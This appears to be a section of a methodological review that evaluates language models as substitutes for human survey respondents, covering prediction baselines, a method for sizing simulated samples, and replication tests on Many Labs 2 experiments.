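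Some studies test whether a model can predict a particular person's answer. A natural standard is a prediction based on other people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. For each question, four models answered as each of about 100 real people, given facts such as the person's age, sex and education.

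The simplest baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other people with the same characteristics. Others were statistical models that learn to predict answers from those characteristics. On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than a learned baseline. On the World Values Survey, their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower than the baseline's.

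Group membership also predicted the models' answers far better than it predicts people's. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues used the models to choose which group to target, the choice was wrong in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

The baselines have an advantage because they are built from the answers of people who took the same survey, so they reflect peculiarities of those respondents that a language model has no information about. A lookup table built from another provider's panel would be a fairer comparison. But the advantage probably explains little of the gap of 11 to 22 points, because a difference of three or four points between panels would rarely change which answer is the most common.

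Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures don't fully support their claim that a model playing an individual adds no information beyond the person's demographics, because a forecast that is worse than a baseline can still improve it when the two are combined. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested for added information more directly by mixing each decision model's probabilities with the answer frequencies of other respondents. The mixtures were between 0.5% worse and 0.9% better than those frequencies alone, and none was clearly better. A regression on the same facts about each person improved the forecasts by only 1.0%, so those facts contained little useful information for any method.

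### How many respondents is a model worth?

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, reverse the usual question. Instead of checking whether a model's answer lies in an interval around the human value, they build an interval from simulated answers and ask whether it contains the human value. For a yes-or-no question, $k$ simulated answers with average $\bar y_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ give the 95% interval

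$$\bar y_k \pm 1.96\, s_k\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

where $C$ is a number above 1 that widens the interval, set to 2 in their experiments.

Simulated answers cost very little, so a researcher might be tempted to generate a million of them. The interval would then close in on the model's own average and miss the human value. In one of their illustrations, 40% of people would say yes but the model's simulated people say yes 60% of the time. With six answers or fewer, the interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18 answers onwards it excludes the correct value. The aim is to find a number in between:

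1. Take a set of questions that people have already answered, and simulate many answers to each.
2. For each possible $k$, calculate the interval from the first $k$ simulated answers to every question. Count the questions for which the observed human average lies outside.
3. Choose the largest $k$ for which that share is at most 2.5%, provided that it is also at most 2.5% for every smaller $k$.
4. Generate that many answers for a new question of a similar kind.

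The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the observed human averages contain sampling error. An interval that misses the true human value can still contain the observed average by chance, so the count may include only about half of the misses.

With $m$ questions in step 1, the method guarantees coverage of roughly 95% minus $\sqrt{2/m}$, on average over new questions drawn from the same pool. Huang and colleagues tested the method with eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and 412 mathematics questions from an education platform. They used three-fifths of the questions to choose $k$. For the opinion questions, $m$ was therefore 231 and the guaranteed coverage only about 86%, but on the remaining questions the estimated share of misses was close to the target or below it.

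The chosen number divided by $C$ has a simple interpretation. It is roughly the number of real respondents whose average would be as reliable as the model's. If a model's average is within $g$ points of the human one on 95% of questions, and its answers have a standard deviation of $s$, that number is about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{g}\right)^2$$

The same formula can apply to human panels, though Huang and colleagues don't use it that way. The difference between two panels' true means has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. In the following table, individual answers again have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the three models' typical gaps are the distances of models A, B and C from the average of the eight panels.

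| Source of the answers | Gap on 95% of questions | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Model with gaps like A's | Up to 2 points | 600 |
| Another provider's panel, τ = 1.9 | Up to 5.3 points | 87 |
| Model with gaps like B's | Up to 7 points | 49 |
| Another provider's panel, τ = 4.23 | Up to 11.7 points | 17 |
| Model with gaps like C's | Up to 14 points | 12 |

A model worth 49 respondents can be a better substitute for a human panel than another provider's panel would be. If providers differ as much as in the eight-panel example, the other panel would be worth only about 17 respondents, even if it had a million members. With a typical τ, however, the other panel would be worth more than the model.

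The answer to the question in the paper's title therefore depends on which respondents we mean. The Pew questions measure a model's worth in respondents from Pew's own panel. The answer also depends on the spread of the simulated answers. If a model's answers have half the spread of people's, the same gaps make the model worth a quarter as many respondents.

### Results from many laboratories

Many Labs 2 repeated 28 published experiments across multiple laboratories, so its data contain the differences between sources that the other studies lack. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open models on 14 of these experiments, with about 1,000 simulated answers per condition. The laboratories had confirmed nine of the 14 findings and failed to confirm five. The paper counted a model as confirming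 a finding if the model's effect was statistically significant and in the original direction.

They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's confirmations that were correct with the share of replicable findings that it confirmed. The highest of the four F1 scores in their abstract is 77%, for Mistral 7B, which confirmed five of seven replicable findings and wrongly confirmed one of four others. Three other experiments gave no usable answers. A program that labeled every finding replicable would have scored 78% on the same 11 experiments, so the 77% alone is no evidence that the model can tell replicable findings from others.

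The confirmations are better evidence. Llama 3 8B never confirmed a finding that the laboratories had rejected, at any of the four temperatures, but it confirmed at most half of the replicable findings. When a model gave the same answer every time, no effect could be calculated, and the researchers counted this as a failure to replicate. A model can therefore get credit for rejecting a bad finding only because its answers didn't vary.

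The number of simulated answers also affects the verdict. An effect must reach about 0.09 standard deviations to be significant with 1,000 answers per condition, and about 0.28 with 100. GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 showed an effect of 0.10 in an experiment on whether reading about order in nature makes people more willing to pursue their goals. That was just significant, so it counted as a confirmation, although the laboratories had found no significant effect. With 500 answers per condition, the same effect would not have been significant and would have counted as a correct rejection.

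This comparison uses only a pooled yes or no from the laboratories, so it ignores the size of a model's effect. In one experiment, people judged whether a company's vice-president had intentionally caused a side effect of his decision, and they were more likely to say yes when the side effect was harmful. GPT-4o showed the same tendency, which counts as agreement, but at a temperature of 0.5 its effect was 21.55 standard deviations. Saynova and colleagues report that no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2.0.

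That result would fall outside a prediction interval for a new laboratory, even under generous assumptions. The largest τ that Holzmeister and colleagues found in such projects was 0.69. If the average effect were 2.0 and τ were 0.69, only about one new laboratory in 40 would have a true effect above 3.4. At the two lowest temperatures, the models' effects exceeded 4.0 in 12 cases.

These huge effects arise because the models' answers barely vary, which makes the divisor in Cohen's d tiny. Suppose two versions of a question differ by one point on average, for people and for a model. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for people's answers and 0.1 for the model's, the effect is 0.67 for people and 10 for the model. If researchers divided the model's difference by the human standard deviation instead, the two effects would be equal.

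None of these studies tests a model against a prediction interval for a new human panel. The table lists what each would need to do so.

| Study | Human standard | Human variation included | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoq and Weninger | Effects in one Prolific sample | Sampling error in the significance tests, none when comparing the sizes of effects | The same experiment with several providers |
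| Saynova and colleagues | Pooled verdict of many laboratories | None when comparing verdicts | Each laboratory's own result |
| *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* | Two sets of texts from one collection | Sampling error | Collections from several outlets |
| Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė | Second sample from the same survey | Sampling error | The same items in independently recruited samples |
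| Chen and colleagues | Predictions from other respondents to the same survey | Sampling error | The same questions in other organisations' surveys |
| Huang and colleagues | Average answers from one source | Sampling error | Several sources' answers to the same questions |

Most of these additions would require new data, but the Many Labs 2 laboratories have already collected the data for their experiments. Researchers could use the effect and standard error from each laboratory to estimate μ and τ for every experiment, calculate both intervals, and see where a model's effect falls.
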